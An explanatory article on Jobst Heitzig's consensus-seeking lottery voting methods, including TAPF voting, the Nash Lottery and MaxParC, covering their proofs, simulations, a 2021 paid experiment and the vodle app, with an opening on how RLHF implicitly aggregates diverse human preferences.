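# Jobst Heitzig's consensus-seeking voting methods and their use in setting the goals of AI systems

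## The problem of the deciding majority and the first method of 2012

People disagree about how an AI system should behave, so if one system is to serve all of them, someone has to choose a rule for combining their views into a single set of goals. Social choice theory is the mathematical study of such rules. Jobst Heitzig, a mathematician at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research in Germany, has worked in this field since about 2010, mainly on voting methods that use a lottery to give minorities a real share of power and everyone a reason to compromise. More recently, Heitzig and co-authors have argued that AI developers should draw on social choice theory.

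People disagree widely about how AI systems should answer. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) studied 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied substantially more than the answers of 21 leading language models. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible answers to contested prompts. Their rankings agreed about 80% of the time with those a model derived from the company's written rules, and the disagreements clustered around political content, sexual content and critiques of pseudoscience. OpenAI conceded that no single default will satisfy everyone on some questions, and it decided internally which changes to adopt. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) published the criteria behind those rankings (Zoë Hitzig, not Jobst Heitzig). Some of the criteria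 conflict directly. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny (one man having several wives) in rural Senegal, one criterion is to leave out moral or religious commentary unless the user asks for it, and another is to include the relevant Islamic context.

Developers already merge such judgements, without having openly chosen a rule for doing so. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard step in training chatbots, annotators compare two answers to a prompt and pick the better one. Developers fit a reward model, a program that scores every answer, to predict those picks, and then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that when annotators disagree, a fully flexible model with unlimited data ranks answers by the Borda count, an old voting rule based on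 how often a random annotator prefers an answer to a random alternative. They imagine a college-advice chatbot whose users are mostly well-off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which benefits the majority slightly and greatly harms the students who need it. Many developers first reduce each comparison to a majority verdict. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that the implicit rule is then Copeland's, which ranks answers by the number of head-to-head majority contests they win. Conitzer, Freedman, Heitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, call such training on diverse feedback "a rather intransparent or flawed form of preference aggregation".

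Heitzig's work on voting began before the move to AI safety and had nothing to do with AI. Heitzig took a doctorate in mathematics in 2002 and joined the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research in 2010, according to the institute's short CV, *Dr. Jobst Heitzig* (2026). In *Jobst Heitzig*, a profile on the website of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety organisation, Heitzig describes working on climate and sustainability until 2023, then leaving for AI safety out of frustration with the lack of collective action. Heitzig wrote the first voting paper, *Some chance for consensus* (Heitzig and Simmons, 2010), with Forest Simmons of Portland Community College in Oregon. They thanked an internet mailing list on election methods for shaping many of its ideas. The paper appeared online in 2010 and in a journal issue in 2012, and the method is usually dated to 2012. Heitzig and Simmons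 set out to repair consensus decision-making in groups such as committees.

### Majorities, lotteries and power

Under most voting rules, a bare majority can decide the outcome alone. Heitzig, Simmons and Constantino (2024), in *Fair group decisions via non-deterministic proportional consensus*, call a method majoritarian if any group of more than half the voters can guarantee that its option wins. They show that plurality voting, approval voting, instant-runoff voting and range voting (in which voters score the options) are majoritarian, as is every method that always elects an option able to beat each rival head to head when there is one, such as Copeland's rule. The Borda count is a partial exception because a group needs two thirds of the votes to guarantee a win, but a group that large can still decide the outcome alone.

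Voting methods can divide power more finely by using chance. A lottery here means a set of winning probabilities for the options, adding up to 1. In Random Ballot, the simplest voting method that produces a lottery, every voter names one option, an official draws one ballot at random, and the option on it wins. Jacobs and Heitzig (2024) point out in *Should We Vote in Non-Deterministic Elections?* that a group with 51% of the votes then has a 51% chance of getting its way. A group with 10% has a 10% chance. This property is called proportional power, and it means that any m of N voters can guarantee an option of their choice a winning probability of at least m/N, whatever the others do. Voters also have no reason to misreport their favourite, because a ballot matters only if the official draws it, and then it alone decides the outcome.

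For the same reason, though, Random Ballot gives voters no incentive to compromise. Even if they all have the same excellent second choice, nobody will name it, so it cannot win.

### Why consensus procedures stall

Groups that dislike majority rule often try to reach consensus through discussion instead, but much then depends on what happens if they fail. Heitzig and Simmons give the example of ten people choosing between A, the status quo; B, a motion to change it; and C, an amended version of the motion. Six favour A, four favour B, and all ten find C almost as good as their favourite.

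The six have a reason to refuse C, even though it looks like the obvious answer. They get A by refusing, whether failure to agree leaves the status quo in place or leads to a majority vote, so they refuse. Anyone who gains from the fallback has the same reason to block agreement. Among voters who think strategically, the procedure then amounts to the fallback preceded by some discussion.

Heitzig and Simmons kept the search for consensus and changed the fallback to Random Ballot. The six supporters of A now compare the certainty of C with a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of B, instead of with A itself. This is the benchmark lottery, which Random Ballot produces when everyone names their true favourite. Suppose each voter values their favourite at 100, the other side's favourite at 0, and C at 90. The benchmark lottery is then worth 60 to a supporter of A and 40 to a supporter of B, so both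 do better with C. An option is a potential consensus if no voter likes it less than the benchmark lottery and at least one likes it more.

The larger faction still gets better terms, in proportion to its size. Supporters of A will reject any compromise worth less than 60 to them, while supporters of B will accept any worth more than 40.

### Two ballots and a theorem

In the basic method, each voter secretly fills in two ballots. They mark the option they propose as the consensus on the consensus ballot and their favourite on the fallback ballot. If all voters mark the same option on the consensus ballot, that option wins. Otherwise, an official draws one fallback ballot at random, and the favourite marked on it wins. In the example, C wins if all ten voters mark it on the consensus ballot. If nine mark C and one marks A, the winner is drawn, with a 60% chance for A and 40% for B. The status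 quo has no special standing, and any group can secure a chance of winning proportional to its size by marking its own option on both ballots.

Heitzig and Simmons first prove that voters do best to be honest on the fallback ballot, by the same reasoning as for Random Ballot. Their Theorem 1 then assumes that voters name their favourites sincerely and that at least one potential consensus exists. It also assumes perfect information, meaning that voters know one another's preferences, and that voters can talk before voting but cannot sign binding contracts.

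The theorem identifies which patterns of voting are stable, meaning that no group of voters, from a single person up to the whole electorate, can change its votes together so that some member gains and none loses. Under these assumptions the stable patterns are exactly those that meet three conditions:

- All voters mark the same option on the consensus ballot. If several options qualify, they may use a shared random signal to settle which one to mark.
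- Nobody prefers the benchmark lottery to an option chosen in this way.
- No other lottery would be better for some voters and worse for none.

In the ten-voter example, only C qualifies, because B's supporters prefer the draw to A and A's supporters prefer the draw to B.

To prove this, suppose everyone plans to mark C and some of the ten consider doing otherwise. They cannot elect a different option by consensus, because the remaining voters have marked C. They can only break the unanimity, which replaces C with the benchmark lottery, and none of them prefers that. All ten together could bring about any outcome, but every alternative to C makes at least one of them worse off. Conversely, a voting pattern that leads to the lottery cannot last, because all ten would gain by moving to C together. A pattern that elects A cannot last either, because a single supporter of B would block it.

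The Nash equilibrium, the more usual test in game theory, requires only that no voter could gain by changing their vote alone, and many failures pass it here. Suppose all ten mark their favourite on both ballots, so that the consensus ballots split six to four. No single voter can create unanimity, so none gains by changing alone, and the group remains stuck with a draw that all ten like less than C. A strong Nash equilibrium is a set of votes from which no group of voters can gain by changing its votes together. Ten marks for C meet this condition, but the six-to-four split does not, because all ten would gain by switching to C together. Heitzig and Simmons use a stricter, related concept, the "very strong correlated equilibrium", which also covers voters who coordinate through a mediator or a shared random signal.

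Much therefore depends on whether the voters can coordinate. Ten people around a table who know roughly what the others want can agree to mark C, but thousands of strangers may have no way to do this, so their vote could stay split even though a consensus exists.

Sometimes there are several potential consensuses and the voters have not agreed which one to mark. Heitzig and Simmons therefore add a third ballot, on which voters rate every option. An official draws one consensus ballot, and the option on it wins if every voter has rated it at least as highly as their average rating for the fallback lottery, weighted by each option's chance of winning. Otherwise a random fallback ballot decides. Voters with ordinary expected utilities do best to give their true ratings, because these are used only to compare the drawn option with the lottery. On the fallback ballot, however, voters can gain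 by naming a more extreme favourite than their real one, which makes the lottery less attractive to others and so wins support for a compromise. An anonymous referee suggested a simpler version for assemblies, in which the assembly goes through the options in random order, elects the first to which everyone agrees, and uses Random Ballot if there is none.

### The lone holdout and TAPF voting

All these versions require unanimity, so a single holdout can send the whole group to the draw, whether that voter dislikes the compromise or has filled in the ballot wrongly. That risk is worth running in a committee, but in an electorate of thousands somebody will almost certainly object. Heitzig and colleagues later described the methods of 2012 as precursors that support only full consensus.

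Larger groups can more realistically hope for a partial consensus, a compromise that some but not all factions prefer to their share of the benchmark lottery. Any fixed threshold below unanimity, such as 90%, would be arbitrary, and the group might well quarrel over it, so Heitzig and Simmons let each voter set a personal one. They called the method TAPF voting, after the four entries on the ballot: a threshold above 50% and up to 100%, one or more "agreeable" consensus options, a "preferred" consensus from among these, and a favourite.

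To count the votes, an official looks for the largest coalition in which every member's threshold is met. A member's threshold is met if the people in the coalition whose preferred consensus is an option that member finds agreeable make up at least the member's chosen percentage of the whole electorate. Only one largest coalition can exist, because merging two coalitions that meet this condition gives another that does. The official then draws one ballot at random. The preferred consensus on that ballot wins if the voter is in the coalition, and otherwise the favourite on it wins.

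The worked example again has ten voters but adds a fourth option, D, which is the status quo plus some monetary compensation. Six voters rank the options A, D, C, B and the other four rank them B, C, D, A. Every voter except one supporter of B prefers both C and D to the benchmark lottery, which gives A 60% and B 40%. These nine voters set their thresholds at 90% and mark both C and D as agreeable. Six of them name D as their preferred consensus and three name C. The nine form a coalition. The remaining voter stays with B but can no longer block the agreement, and the winning probabilities are 60% for D, 30% for C and 10% for B.

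The high threshold discourages members from leaving the coalition. A supporter of B who left to vote for B would reduce the coalition to eight, below everyone's threshold, and bring back the draw between A and B, which that voter likes less. If the nine had set their thresholds at 80%, the same voter would have gained by leaving, because the other eight would still have met their thresholds and the result would have been 60% D, 20% C and 20% B. So the nine must know quite precisely how many of them there are, because a threshold that is too low gives members a reason to leave, and one of 100% lets the single holdout defeat them again.

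The terms must also be a little better than in the unanimous case. A supporter of A gets 60 from the benchmark lottery on the earlier scale, and under the agreement a tenth of the winning probability still goes to B, which is worth nothing to that voter. C and D must therefore be worth about 67 on average, weighted by their chances, for that voter to benefit from the agreement. This is why the definition of partial consensus compares the compromise with the cooperating factions' share of the benchmark lottery, where A would have had two thirds of the nine-tenths that the coalition controls.

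Heitzig and Simmons did not prove a counterpart of Theorem 1 for TAPF voting. They gave the example and a list of properties, including proportional power. The outcome is also still more random than it needs to be. If nine people would all accept both C and D, the choice between the two still depends on the draw. Each voter also has only one threshold, which applies to all the options they find agreeable, even if they like some much more than others. MaxParC, the later method by Heitzig, Simmons and the behavioural scientist Sara Constantino, lets voters set a separate condition for each option.

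## How the Nash Lottery and MaxParC work, and what has been proved

Heitzig and colleagues present MaxParC alongside the Nash Lottery, which calculates a compromise directly from the voters' ratings. An example adapted from their test case shows how both methods work. A hundred voters form factions of 55, 25 and 20, whose favourites are X1, X2 and X3. Every voter values their own favourite at 1 and the other two at 0. There are also two compromise options. Y appeals only to the first two factions, while everyone likes Z fairly well.

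| Faction | Favourite | Value of Y | Value of Z | Value of the benchmark lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 voters | X1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.55 |
| 25 voters | X2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| 20 voters | X3 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.20 |

The benchmark lottery gives X1 a 55% chance, X2 25% and X3 20%. All three factions prefer Z to this lottery, so Z is a potential consensus. Under a majoritarian method, however, the 55% faction can elect X1.

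### The Nash Lottery

Each voter rates every option, and a computer searches for the winning probabilities that make this sum as large as possible:

Σᵢ ln(Σₓ rᵢₓ pₓ)

Here rᵢₓ is voter i's rating of option x, and pₓ is the probability that x wins. The inner sum is the voter's expected rating of the outcome. The computer takes the natural logarithm, ln, of this expected rating and adds up the results for all voters. Maximising this total also maximises the product of the expected ratings, much as the mathematician John Nash proposed for bargaining problems. In *Fair mixing*, Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2017) studied the same rule for voters who either like or dislike each option.

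Suppose first that voters rate only their favourites above zero. The sum is then 55 ln p₁ + 25 ln p₂ + 20 ln p₃. It increases at the rate 55/p₁ as X1's probability rises, and at the rates 25/p₂ and 20/p₃ for X2 and X3. At the maximum the three rates must be equal, since otherwise moving probability from one option to another would increase the sum. The probabilities are therefore 55%, 25% and 20%, the same as under Random Ballot.

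Now suppose that everyone also rates Z at 0.8. If Z wins for certain, the sum is 100 ln 0.8, or about −22, compared with about −100 for the benchmark lottery. Small changes do not raise the sum. For example, moving one percentage point of probability from Z to X1 raises the expected rating of each of the 55 by 0.002 but lowers that of each of the other 45 by 0.008. The sum has only one peak, so larger changes do not raise it either, and Z wins for certain.

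The logarithm protects minorities. Range voting in effect maximises the same sum without the logarithm, so each point of probability adds the same amount however much an option already has. The best result is then to give all the probability to one option, and the 55 can make that option X1 by rating all others at zero. With the logarithm, a point of probability adds more for voters who expect little. As p₃ approaches zero, the rate 20/p₃ grows without limit, so no majority can reduce X3's probability to zero.

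Heitzig and Simmons (2020), in *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus*, argue that no other function gives proportional power. Any replacement would need a slope f′ for which 55 f′(0.55), 25 f′(0.25) and 20 f′(0.20) are equal, and likewise for every other division of the electorate. Only a slope proportional to 1/p meets this condition, and that is the slope of the logarithm. (Their derivation compares two factions, which leaves a few other functions possible. Adding a third rules them out.)

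Heitzig and colleagues name three drawbacks of the Nash Lottery. They know of no way to find the winning probabilities with pen and paper, so voters have to trust a numerical calculation. In their simulations, it also relies more on chance than MaxParC does. And raising the rating of one option can help a different one. Heitzig and Simmons give an example in *Fair and efficient collective decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus*, where two voters rate options A, B and C at (6, 0, 2) and (0, 12, 9). A gets 25%, C gets 75% and B gets nothing. If the first voter raises A from 6 to 12, A and B get 50% each, even though that voter rates B at zero.

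### Free-riding on a compromise

MaxParC builds on a simpler method, the Conditional Utilitarian Rule, which Conal Duddy introduced in 2015. Voters approve as many options as they like. An official draws one ballot at random, and the winner is the option approved on that ballot that has the most approvals across all ballots.

Aziz and colleagues prove that under this rule nobody gains by misreporting, provided that voters only like or dislike each option. But the rule can be inefficient, meaning that another lottery may be better for some voters and worse for none. Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Stong had already proved that no rule can be efficient in this sense, ensure that nobody gains by misreporting, and guarantee each of n voters an option they like with probability at least 1/n. The Nash Lottery is efficient, but voters can sometimes gain by misreporting.

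In the example, voters like Z but like their favourites more, and the proof no longer applies. If everyone approves Z along with their favourite, Z wins for certain and is worth 0.8 to each voter. If the 25 then withdraw their approval of Z, it still has 75 approvals, more than any other option, so it wins whenever the official draws one of those 75 ballots. The 25 get 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 = 0.85, while everyone else drops to 0.6.

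The other factions have the same incentive. Withdrawing moves a faction's share of the probability from an option it values at 0.8 to one it values at 1, whatever the others do. If all three withdraw, the result is the benchmark lottery, which they all like less than Z.

The Nash Lottery has the same weakness if voters rate Z at its true worth. If the 25 voters lower their rating of Z to 0 and the others keep theirs at 0.8, the formula gives Z 75% and X2 25%, and the 25 again get 0.85. To deter this, the others would have to understate how much they like Z.

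### Conditional approval in MaxParC

In MaxParC, voters can make their approval of an option depend on how many others approve it. The idea comes from the sociologist Mark Granovetter's threshold model, in which people join a collective action once enough others have joined. Each voter rates their willingness to approve each option from 0 to 100. A rating of r means "I approve this option if less than r percent of voters do not approve it", with 0 meaning never and 100 meaning always. Among 100 voters, a rating of 1 means "I approve if everyone else does", because a single refusal is already 1%.

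These conditions refer to one another, so someone has to work out which of them hold. For each option, an official does the following:

1. Sort the ballots by their rating of the option, lowest first.
2. Go up the list to the first ballot whose rating is higher than the percentage of ballots before it.
3. Count that voter and everyone after them as approving the option, and everyone before them as not approving it.

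Suppose the 20 voters rate Z at 0, the 25 rate it at 15 and the 55 rate it at 50. The 20 do not approve Z. Because 20% is above 15, the 25 do not approve it either. Now 45% do not approve, which is below 50, so the 55 approve.

Sometimes more than one answer fits the conditions. If all 100 voters rate Z at 1, the conditions hold if everyone approves Z and also if nobody does. The procedure picks the answer in which everyone approves. The post introducing vodle, the app that runs MaxParC, calls this the "largest" solution (*Announcing vodle, a web app for consensus-aiming collective decisions*). There is only one largest solution, for the same reason as in TAPF voting.

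The official then applies the Conditional Utilitarian Rule to these approvals. In effect, each voter holds 1% of the winning probability, which goes to the option with the most approvals among those the voter approves. Average ratings break ties.

If all voters in the example rate their favourite at 100, Z at 1 and everything else at 0, everyone approves Z and Z wins for certain. If the 25 then lower their rating of Z to 0, the other 75 voters' condition for approving Z is no longer met, so they stop approving it too. All votes return to the favourites, which produces the benchmark lottery. The 25 then get 0.25 instead of 0.8, whereas the same move gave them 0.85 under the Conditional Utilitarian Rule.

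Without Z, the first two factions can agree on Y. They know the 20 will never approve it, so they rate it at 21, which means they approve Y as long as no more than 20 voters refuse. Y then wins with probability 80% and X3 with 20%. The agreement is worth 0.72 to each of the 80, compared with 0.55 or 0.25 under the benchmark lottery, and the 20 still get 0.20. If either faction withdraws, far more than 20 voters do not approve Y, so the other faction stops approving it too.

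### Proofs and conjectures

Heitzig and colleagues prove in Proposition 1 of their paper that both methods treat all voters alike and all options alike, and that both give proportional power. The proof of proportional power for MaxParC is short. If m voters rate one option at 100 and all others at 0, they approve only that option, so their m shares go to it whatever the other voters do.

Both methods are also efficient in the sense that an option cannot win if there is another option that every voter rates higher. This is weaker than the efficiency in *Fair mixing*, which compares whole lotteries. When voters use only the ratings 0 and 100, MaxParC is the same as the Conditional Utilitarian Rule, so it can produce a lottery even when another lottery would be better for some voters and worse for none.

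MaxParC does better than the Nash Lottery on monotonicity. Under MaxParC, raising one option's rating never increases another option's chances, and removing an option never reduces the chances of those that remain. This is because MaxParC works out the approvals for each option separately. A higher rating for Z can only add approvals for Z, so votes can only move towards Z.

Proposition 1 also states that MaxParC "almost surely" picks a winner with certainty rather than by lottery. This means that if ratings were drawn at random from a continuous range, none would be exactly 0, so everyone would approve every option and the one with the highest average rating would win. Real voters have good reason to rate options they dislike at exactly 0, so the result does not show that lotteries will be rare in practice. A voter who rates a disliked option 1 instead of 0 agrees to let it win if everyone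 else accepts it.

Propositions 2 and 3 concern strong Nash equilibria and apply only to cases structured like the example, where three factions each act as a single player and vote once. Proposition 2 requires everyone to value Z above the largest faction's share of the vote, which holds here because 0.8 exceeds 0.55. It also requires Z to be worth at least as much to the first two factions as an 80% chance of Y, which is worth 0.72. Under these conditions, MaxParC has a strong Nash equilibrium in which Z wins for certain.

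The proof uses the ratings of 1 described above. A group can shift probability away from Z only if one of its members stops approving Z, but then every outsider stops too, and the group can distribute only its own votes. The 55 and the 25 together would control 80 votes, and their best option would be to put them all on Y, which would give each voter in the group 0.72.

Proposition 3 removes Z and requires the first two factions to value Y at more than 55/80, or about 0.69. Above that value, the faction of 55 prefers an 80% chance of Y to a 55% chance of X1. Under these conditions, there is a strong Nash equilibrium in which Y has an 80% chance of winning and X3 has a 20% chance.

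This second equilibrium holds only if factions cannot pay one another. Suppose the 55 pay the 20 to rate Y at 100, and 20 of the 55 then rate Y at 0. Only 20 voters still refuse Y, so Y keeps its 80%, but the remaining 20% now goes to X1. Each of the 55 gains 0.2 and each of the 20 loses 0.2, so the 55 gain enough to cover the payment. No such deal can upset the equilibrium at Z, because no group could increase its members' combined value by leaving it.

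The 2020 preprint extends the result for Z to any number of factions and lets any set of individual voters change their ballots together. It also describes a case where the strong equilibrium fails. Six voters form factions of one, two, two and one. The first two factions share one compromise and the last two share another. Each faction values its favourite at 100 and its shared compromise at 75. If each pair backs its compromise, both compromises get a 50% chance of winning, which is worth 37.5 to every voter. The two middle factions can raise their own value to about 46 by approving each other's favourites instead. However, either of them can then betray the other, which gives the betrayer about 79 and leaves its partner with 12.5. Heitzig and Simmons conjecture that this risk will generally hold broad compromises together, but they have not proved it.

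The corresponding claims about strong equilibria for the Nash Lottery are also conjectures. Heitzig and colleagues propose that voters rate Z at their own faction's share, here 0.55, 0.25 and 0.20. At these ratings Z ties with the benchmark lottery and wins only on a tie-break, and if the faction of 25 lowers its rating to zero, the result is the benchmark lottery again. The preprint works through a case with two equal factions and finds an equilibrium of this kind. A general proof would have to cover many more ways voters could deviate, and the Nash Lottery lacks the monotonicity that made the proof for MaxParC manageable.

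### Stubborn voters and safe ratings

The ratings of 1 that deter free-riders also give every voter a veto, as in the 2012 method. If 99 voters rate Z at 1 and one rates it at 0, then 1% do not approve Z. Because this is not less than 1%, the other 99 do not approve it either, and the group falls back to the benchmark lottery.

Higher ratings solve this problem. If the other 99 rate Z at 10, Z keeps 99% and the holdout's favourite gets 1%. But higher ratings also let more voters free-ride, because those who rate Z at 10 still approve it if up to nine others refuse, whatever their reasons. If there is no stubborn voter, nine of the 25 can withdraw from Z and vote for X2, which raises their own value from 0.8 to 0.818 and lowers that of the 55 and the 20 to 0.728. A tenth withdrawal would end the agreement. Even a single voter gains slightly by withdrawing, so unanimous approval at a rating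 of 10 is not an equilibrium.

Heitzig and Simmons suggest several rules of thumb for choosing a rating. Under the most cautious, a voter tolerates as many refusals as possible without ending up worse off than under the benchmark lottery, even if every refuser votes for an option the voter dislikes. For the 55 this gives a rating of about 31 for Z, since a 69% chance of Z is worth about 0.55 to them. The rule protects them from doing worse than under Random Ballot, but 31 is more than 25, so the 25 can withdraw and get 0.85 again. Voters can also raise their ratings to allow for people who will rate only their favourite, which lets still more people free-ride.

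### Whether voters reach the good equilibrium

The propositions show that a good equilibrium exists, but not that voters will find it. As with the 2012 method, voters can get stuck in a Nash equilibrium where everyone backs only their favourite, as the preprint acknowledges. To escape it, they would have to know that Z is acceptable to everyone and expect one another to raise Z to 1. Heitzig and Simmons call for an in-depth study of the full sets of equilibria.

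Partial consensus requires more exact knowledge, as in TAPF voting. If the 80 voters who like Y expect only 15 holdouts and rate Y at 16, nobody approves Y, so it has no chance of winning.

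## What simulations, a paid experiment and the vodle app show

The proofs don't show how often groups would reach a compromise in practice, or what they would give up for proportional power. Heitzig and co-authors have studied both questions with computer simulations and a paid experiment. Heitzig has also built vodle, an app that lets any group use MaxParC.

### Simulated votes

In early simulations in the 2012 paper, Heitzig and Simmons placed voters and options at random points in a space of political positions, with voters preferring the options closest to them. They then looked for the compromise option that the most voters preferred to the benchmark lottery. In about 57% of cases, this was also the option with the highest total value to all voters. They assumed that everyone who preferred the compromise to the benchmark lottery would support it, and did not simulate the voting itself.

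For the 2024 study, Heitzig and colleagues also simulated voting, applying ten methods to almost three million artificial decisions. Five were majoritarian: plurality, approval, range and instant-runoff voting, and the Simpson–Kramer method, which elects the option whose worst head-to-head result is the least bad. The other five were Random Ballot, two of the unanimity methods from 2012, the Nash Lottery and MaxParC. Heitzig and Simmons describe an earlier run in detail in the 2020 preprint. Each decision had 9 to 999 voters and 3 to 9 options. In half of the decisions, one option was a compromise they had constructed from the others.

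They generated the voters' preferences in five ways. In the unstructured model, the value of each option to each voter is a random number between 0 and 1. In the block model, voters in the same block have similar tastes. The other three models are spatial, like those of 2012, and an option's value falls with distance either linearly, with the square of the distance, or along a bell curve.

The simulated voters also behaved in different ways:

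- Lazy voters support only their favourite.
- Sincere voters fill in the ballot according to their true preferences.
- Heuristic voters use opinion polls to avoid wasting their vote.
- Trial-and-error voters start sincerely, then try out changes and keep those that help them.
- Factional voters all cast whichever ballot is best for their faction as a whole.

Each decision began with one or more opinion polls. After the vote, the trial-and-error and factional voters had some time to change their ballots in response to the results.

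Heitzig and colleagues measured each voter's satisfaction on a scale from 0%, if their least-liked option was certain to win, to 100%, if their favourite was. Average satisfaction was about 67% for plurality, approval, range and instant-runoff voting, 61% for the Simpson–Kramer method, the Nash Lottery and MaxParC, and 57% for Random Ballot and the two methods from 2012. They point out that MaxParC reached 91% of the best score, but Random Ballot, which gives voters no incentive to compromise, reached 85% of it. MaxParC closed four points of the ten-point gap in average satisfaction between Random Ballot and the best methods.

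MaxParC relied less on chance than the Nash Lottery. The entropy of its lotteries, a measure of how unpredictable their outcomes are, was about 56% of Random Ballot's, compared with 77% for the Nash Lottery. On average, the most likely option had a 69% chance of winning under MaxParC and a 56% chance under the Nash Lottery. One option was certain to win in about 19% of decisions under MaxParC and 11% under the Nash Lottery.

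In the simulations, chance played a part in about four out of five decisions, which does not fit well with the same article's remark that MaxParC has the benefit of "relegating coin flips to rare occasions where a consensus cannot be found". Lazy voters, who rate everything except their favourite at 0, account for some of this, because no option can be certain to win unless they all have the same favourite. Half of the voter mixes described in the preprint included lazy voters.

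Heitzig and Simmons also report that, in the earlier run, the constructed compromises had an average chance of winning of 28% under MaxParC, 8% under Random Ballot and 23% under range voting. The Simpson–Kramer method, which is majoritarian, elected them most often, at 43%. Majoritarian methods can therefore elect compromises too, especially when the compromise lies in the middle of a political spectrum and beats each rival head to head.

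Strategic voters gained no clear advantage over lazy ones under any method. However, the simulated factions could not negotiate. Each could only respond to the ballots the others had already cast, so groups that can talk might agree more often than the simulated voters did.

### Welfare and inequality

Whether majoritarian or proportional methods produce more welfare depends on the preference model and on how much weight inequality gets. Heitzig and colleagues use three measures: the average value to voters, the value to the worst-off voter, and Gini–Sen welfare, which lies between the two. They calculate Gini–Sen welfare by taking the lower value in every possible pair of voters and averaging the results.

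Proportional methods do better on this measure in the unstructured model. In a large electorate, voters' values for any one option are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If that option wins, the average value is about 1/2, but the lower of two voters' values averages only about 1/3. A lottery over many options is worth about 1/2 to almost everyone, so its Gini–Sen welfare is close to 1/2.

The ranking reverses in the spatial model where value falls with the square of the distance. Suppose three options lie on a line at −1, 0 and 1. For a voter at 2, they are worth −9, −4 and −1. A coin toss between the two outer options is worth −5 to this voter, so the middle option is better. The same is true for every voter on the line. Majoritarian methods tend to elect such central options, while a lottery gives outlying options a chance. Majoritarian methods also do better in the straight-line model, though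 by less. In the bell-curve model, the differences between methods are negligible.

These scores are based on what voters can expect before the draw. Once an official has drawn a winner, voters in the unstructured model get a single option, and Gini–Sen welfare is back to about 1/3. Heitzig and Simmons therefore suggest reading the scores as averages over a long series of decisions. But under majority rule, gains and losses also even out over time if different people lose each time. The proportional methods' advantage on equality therefore depends on the same people repeatedly being in the minority.

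Heitzig and colleagues also compare MaxParC with range voting, the best majoritarian method in their study. In more than 75% of decisions, the gap between the average voter and the worst-off voter under range voting was at least seven times the difference in average value between range voting and MaxParC. For example, if range voting gives the average voter 0.60 and the worst-off voter 0.11 in such a decision, the gap is 0.49, and MaxParC gives the average voter at least 0.53. They conclude that the loss in average value from fairness and consensus is small compared with the inequality that majority rule causes.

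This comparison does not measure how much of the inequality MaxParC removes. The ratio could be just as high if MaxParC left the worst-off voter no better off. The gap is also likely to be wide in any large electorate, because someone nearly always strongly dislikes the winner. The preprint estimates the loss in total value more directly, on a scale where the option with the lowest total value scores 0 and the one with the highest scores 1. Range voting averaged 0.86, MaxParC 0.73 and Random Ballot 0.64.

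### The experiment of 2021

In the earlier run, an average of 59% of simulated voters preferred the outcome of range voting to that of MaxParC, and 34% preferred MaxParC's outcome. To find out which method real people would choose, Heitzig and colleagues recruited participants in March and April 2021 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

The 616 people who completed the experiment played in groups of five, with new partners in each round. Each group had to choose one of five ways to divide points among its members, each point worth one US cent. One option favoured a majority of three, two favoured members of the minority, and the other two were a partial and a full compromise. Each participant was randomly assigned a fixed "advantage value", which determined how often they were in the majority. Everyone played eight rounds with Plurality Voting, then eight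 with MaxParC, then two with whichever method they preferred.

In theory, self-interested groups elect the majority's option under Plurality Voting and the full compromise under MaxParC. Heitzig and colleagues calculated that 44.8% of participants would choose MaxParC if everyone were rational and self-interested, but 32% did, with a confidence interval of 29% to 36%.

Over 68% of participants agreed or strongly agreed that MaxParC was fair. At least 36% must therefore have considered it fair and still chosen Plurality Voting. Participants earned about the same under both methods, averaging 35.5 points per round under MaxParC and 36.3 under Plurality Voting.

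The earnings leave it unclear how often groups elected the compromise. Heitzig and colleagues write that MaxParC was more likely to lead to the socially optimal option. If that option also had the highest total payout, groups that reliably elected it should have earned more under MaxParC, but participants earned slightly less. Heitzig and colleagues do not report how often groups elected the full compromise in the main text of the article.

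Participants' choices largely reflected their own interests. Those with higher advantage values were more likely to choose Plurality Voting, as were those who had earned more under it than under MaxParC. People who found MaxParC difficult also tended to choose Plurality Voting, but this effect was no longer statistically significant once the analysis included advantage, earnings and risk aversion. Neither participants' attitudes to inequality nor how unequal the payouts were in their session predicted the choice.

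Participants who were more averse to risk chose MaxParC more often. Heitzig and colleagues had expected the opposite, because MaxParC can end in a lottery. These participants also tended to rate the full compromise higher, which makes a lottery less likely. This fits the theory that people who dislike chance have a stronger reason to compromise.

The experiment lost many of its participants, which limits what it can show about real groups. Of the 1,096 people who started, 420 failed an attention check and 60 dropped out. People who failed questions about the instructions could not continue either, so the 32% describes people who understood the rules at least reasonably well. The share might be lower in the general public, where more people would find MaxParC difficult.

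At least one computer player took part in about 46% of the Plurality Voting rounds and 53% of the MaxParC rounds. These players followed the strategy that theory recommends, so they may have made consensus easier to reach than it would be among five people. But the participants could not communicate, which made it harder to agree on a compromise. All participants used Plurality Voting first, so the order may have affected their choice. Only small sums of money were at stake, whereas real groups often disagree about things that are hard to value in money.

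The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research described the result more positively on its *vodle* page. In an entry dated 12 April 2021, the day the experiment ended, it wrote that most participants understood vodle well and that "almost half of them" preferred it to majority rule. The entry gives no exact figure, and "them" may refer only to those who understood vodle well. The published figure of 32% covers everyone who completed the experiment and is more reliable.

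### The vodle app

Development of vodle began in February 2019, and the experiment used a light version of it. A basic version for general use went online at the end of June 2022. Anyone can create a poll, set a deadline and invite others. Participants then rate the options with sliders or let someone they trust rate an option for them.

Participants can see the current results and change their ratings as often as they like until the deadline, which helps with partial consensus. If the 80 voters who like Y had rated it too low, they could see that nobody was approving it and raise their ratings in time.

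But live results can also help free-riders. A free-rider can see how many people can still withdraw without ending an agreement, and then withdraw just before the deadline, when the others have no time to react.

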